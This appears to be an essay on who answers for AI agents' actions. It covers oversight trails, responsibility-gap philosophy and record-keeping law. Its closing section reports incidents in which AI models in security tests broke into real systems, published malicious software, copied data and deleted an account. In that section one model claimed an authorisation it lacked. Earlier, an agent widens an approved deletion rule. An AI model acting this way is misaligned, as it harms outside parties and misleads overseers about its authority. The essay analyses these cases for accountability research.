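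The third column contains only "no" because sub-agent B chose the surname rule. B can produce an explanation if asked, but it can't pay Ruth or lose its job. The company could switch B off, but that would be control, which Bovens treats as broader than accountability. Because B is the only participant that can't be held accountable, the people around it have to answer for letting it choose the wider rule.

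### Does a better trail put blame in the right place?

The usual case for keeping an oversight trail is roughly this:

1. A better trail shows who decided what.
2. Whoever decided had real control over the result.
3. So a forum that relies on the trail will blame the right people.

The claim about control matters most. If Dana approved something she couldn't have understood or changed, the trail shows who decided, but a forum would still be wrong to blame her.

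In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control, because it sets out what the machine will do. A person who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

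Machines that learn from experience break this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator didn't command this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to take responsibility.

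This argument applies even if B's model doesn't learn on the job. Dana had no manual describing when B might widen a matching rule, and the provider couldn't have predicted this script either.

But people can lack control over a particular act and still control whether acts of that kind do damage. The company could have foreseen that an agent might improvise, even if nobody foresaw that it would use surnames and postcodes. It could have checked the deletion list against the approved rule, or had the script mark records for deletion instead of deleting them. Matthias says something similar in a footnote, where he suggests that the lift's maker might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. His responsibility gap therefore exists for the choice of rule, but it is much smaller for the decision to let an unchecked script delete customer records.

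Matthias also considers having an expert verify every result. He rejects this for his example of a machine that diagnoses cancer where no pathologist is available, arguing that nobody would need the machine if every machine came with an expert. Companies that use agents have a milder version of this problem, because an agent saves little time if a person has to redo its work.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps, the one in culpability. Others concern whether people can explain what a system did, and whether those who build and use it take their duties seriously beforehand. A record of who decided what can help a lot with explanation, but it can't make anyone culpable if no one was.

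In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems and found that blame can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, notes in its summary of her idea that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while the moral one protects the technology at the nearest operator's expense.

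A trail can make this worse. If Dana had clicked yes in a final "Run cleanup.py?" box, the record would show the click with her name and the exact time. Omar's rule would be in a settings file from the spring, and the provider's training choices wouldn't be in the company's records. A forum would find Dana first because her part was the easiest to record.

A fuller record would remedy this, because the prompt and the plan Dana approved would be good evidence in her defence. She should be able to see these records herself, since she may need them against her own employer.

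*The Responsibility Vacuum* describes decisions made when nobody has both the authority to approve them and the capacity to understand them. The paper predicts this wherever decisions arrive faster than people can check them. It uses *G* for the number of decisions that need approval in a given time and *H* for the number a person can properly verify in that time. If agents submit 200 code changes a day and a reviewer can check 20, she has 2.4 minutes for each change in an eight-hour day but needs 24.

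According to the paper, checking drops sharply rather than gradually once *G* passes some multiple of *H*. Reviewers then stop judging the work itself and rely on substitutes, such as passing results from automated tests. Adding tests makes this worse, because reviewers have more passing results to rely on and less reason to open the code. After an incident, the reviewer points to the tests, and the tests depend on the agent's own report that it finished the job. The record is complete, but it doesn't identify anyone who both understood the change and authorised it.

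The paper argues for this but has no data. It doesn't estimate the multiple at which review collapses, and its claim that reviewers can't preserve part of their checking seems too strong. A reviewer with 200 changes could pick the 20 riskiest, read those properly and record that she only skimmed the rest. She would have real control over the 20, and anyone reading the record would know that her other approvals weren't careful.

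The 212 deletions fit the definition of a vacuum, although Dana wasn't overloaded. She had the authority to choose a matching rule and would have understood the wider one in seconds, but nobody showed it to her. This kind of vacuum is easy to fix.

The paper lists three options for when agents make more decisions than people can check. A company can slow its agents down to a pace people can keep up with. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of for each decision. Or it can let the system decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability. Making someone responsible for a batch seems the most practical choice for work like Dana's, provided that person can set limits, demand tests and stop the agents. With those powers, someone responsible for "all agent deletions in the customer table" has real control at that level, even if she never reads a script.

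Kiener thinks the problem is too many responsible people, rather than the gaps in responsibility that others worry about. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a break in the fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car crashes only because both things happen together. Neither person was at fault, but on Kiener's account both are answerable, and neither can use the other as an excuse. Adding more responsible people doesn't reduce the responsibility of each.

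This gives Ruth several people to question about the clean-up instead of none. The approach has limits, some of which Kiener states himself. Most philosophers don't recognise answerability without fault as a real form of moral responsibility, and he calls his argument an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof. An answer can be as uninformative as "I did my best, but I failed". And when many people owe an explanation, each may wait for someone else to answer first.

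The original argument therefore fails, because the person named under "decided" may have had very little control. A weaker version holds: if the trail records what each party chose, could see and had the power to stop, a forum can ask each one about its own part. Whether the forum then judges fairly depends on the people in it.

### Surveillance and defensive approval

A trail this detailed is also a record of employees at work. It can show how long Dana took over each prompt, which plans she rejected and how often an agent had to correct her. The audit of the X-ray experiments measured the scientist's share of the ideas and decisions, and the same software could rank junior staff that way. People who expect to be ranked may stop asking agents naive questions, or do the work in a tool that nobody logs.

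The company can keep most of the benefit with less monitoring if it limits detailed records to actions with serious effects, lets managers see them only to investigate an incident, and rules out their use in performance reviews. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, similarly thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but wants proper records once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. Proper records are also needed when an agent deletes customer data.

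Defensive approval is harder to prevent. If Dana knows that having her name on an approval could get her fired, she may refuse reasonable requests or pass every question to her manager. She may also try to keep her name out of the trail, and a standing permission is an effective way to do that. If a company punishes people for the approvals it can see, they will probably rely more on standing rules and approve fewer requests individually.

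One answer is the "blameless" review, which many engineering teams use to look for causes without disciplining anyone. Bovens's definition allows this, because consequences can include having to fix the problem or losing the power to set such rules. But a review that never considers individual conduct would be wrong if, for example, Omar had ignored three warnings about his rule. The company should decide beforehand which cases go to a disciplinary process, so that staff don't find out afterwards that a review they were told was blameless can lead to discipline.

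### What the law requires of the record

The EU's AI Act contains the most general record-keeping duties for AI systems, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | Automatic logs of events, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system runs |
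| 14 | The provider, when designing the system | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | The provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation that uses the system | Giving oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; monitoring the system; keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |

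These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, many companies that use agents won't have to follow them. Farrag and Saber note that the Act's classification doesn't place coding agents among high-risk systems. Cleaning up duplicate customer records probably wouldn't count as high-risk either.

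The Act requires the log to identify people in one case, which is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from a camera against a database. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who took part in verifying the result, and to include the period of use, the database searched and the input that produced the match.

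This is close to the "checked" field in an oversight trail. It doesn't show how carefully the two people checked, but an investigator would know whom to ask. Article 12 has no such list for other high-risk systems, so a log could probably comply without separating a person's decision from the system's.

California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72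 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law would apply to Dana's employer, and a developer could describe an incident without saying which steps a person chose.

Neither the AI Act nor these state laws contain a general duty to record which decisions people made and which an agent made. Rules for particular fields come closer, such as those on EU trading reports and data storage in automated cars. Lawmakers may add more rules. Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable for tasks they hand to agents. The recommendation covers who must answer for those tasks but doesn't specify what they must record.

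### Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find hidden text by breaking into a fictional company's computer. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was misconfigured. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

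Those mistakes were common to all four incidents. The transcripts also let Anthropic list what people and models added in each case:

| Model | What people or the test set-up added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic had released a version trained without certain exercises in when to stop | Dismissed signs that the internet was real, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a company's database |
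| An internal research model | The test shut down the model's target after 24 hours | Decided that the internet was a replica and broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the test, copied user data and deleted an account |
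| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up didn't work | Broke its own target by accident, tried eight times to give up, and entered an outside system |

Anthropic at first assigned the models a smaller share of the responsibility. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called the events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits what people intend. The report relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

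Most of the evidence for the change came from experiments on the transcripts. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results that way, about 1%. So it could recognise the evidence, but didn't while pursuing the task.

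Anthropic also edited the transcript and reran the model from the step where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

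Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded mainly to evidence about whether it had permission. It went on to access the real company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns and in 67% when Anthropic added proof that the business was real. The rate fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice that access wasn't permitted, and in almost all of those cases the model read the site without changing anything. The rate fell to zero with a direct instruction from the operator. When Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples, but when asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it wasn't authorised.

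Another comparison held the human mistakes fixed and changed the model. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step in every rerun, while Mythos 5 declined in only about 23%. Each rerun covered a single step and began from Mythos 5's history, so the reruns don't show how Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would have behaved from the start. They are still good evidence that the faulty test alone didn't determine the outcome.

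The human part was just as necessary, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. This resembles Carol's software and Dan's tyres, except that one of the two contributors is a model. In Bovens's terms, a model can't be the actor that faces consequences, so its share of the responsibility falls to the company that trained it. Separating the two shares is useful mainly because the human part calls for secure test environments and the model's part calls for better training.

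The clearest human decision in the assessment was which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained only one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded it solely for accepting failure. Staff worried that these tasks made the model lazy and found the version without them much more usable. Safety tests showed only a small difference, so Anthropic released the more usable version. It is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it found no single root cause. The account includes the alternatives, the evidence available at the time and the reason for the choice, so an outsider can ask whether Anthropic gave usability too much weight.

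The misconfiguration is much less clear. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, without explaining what each side had understood or who should have checked the connection. The July report cites the blameless approach and promises to make fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." That is a sensible way to get repairs done, but readers can't tell how much of the fault was Irregular's. A misconfiguration also wouldn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model also took unauthorised actions there.

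Anthropic also had to find the record before anyone could use it. The first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set containing the January incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery, like California's, would not have started in January.

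So far, Anthropic has mostly been judging itself. It has agreed to an outside investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, by METR, which earlier examined the Hugging Face attack. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. METR could ask these employees who was supposed to check the internet connection.
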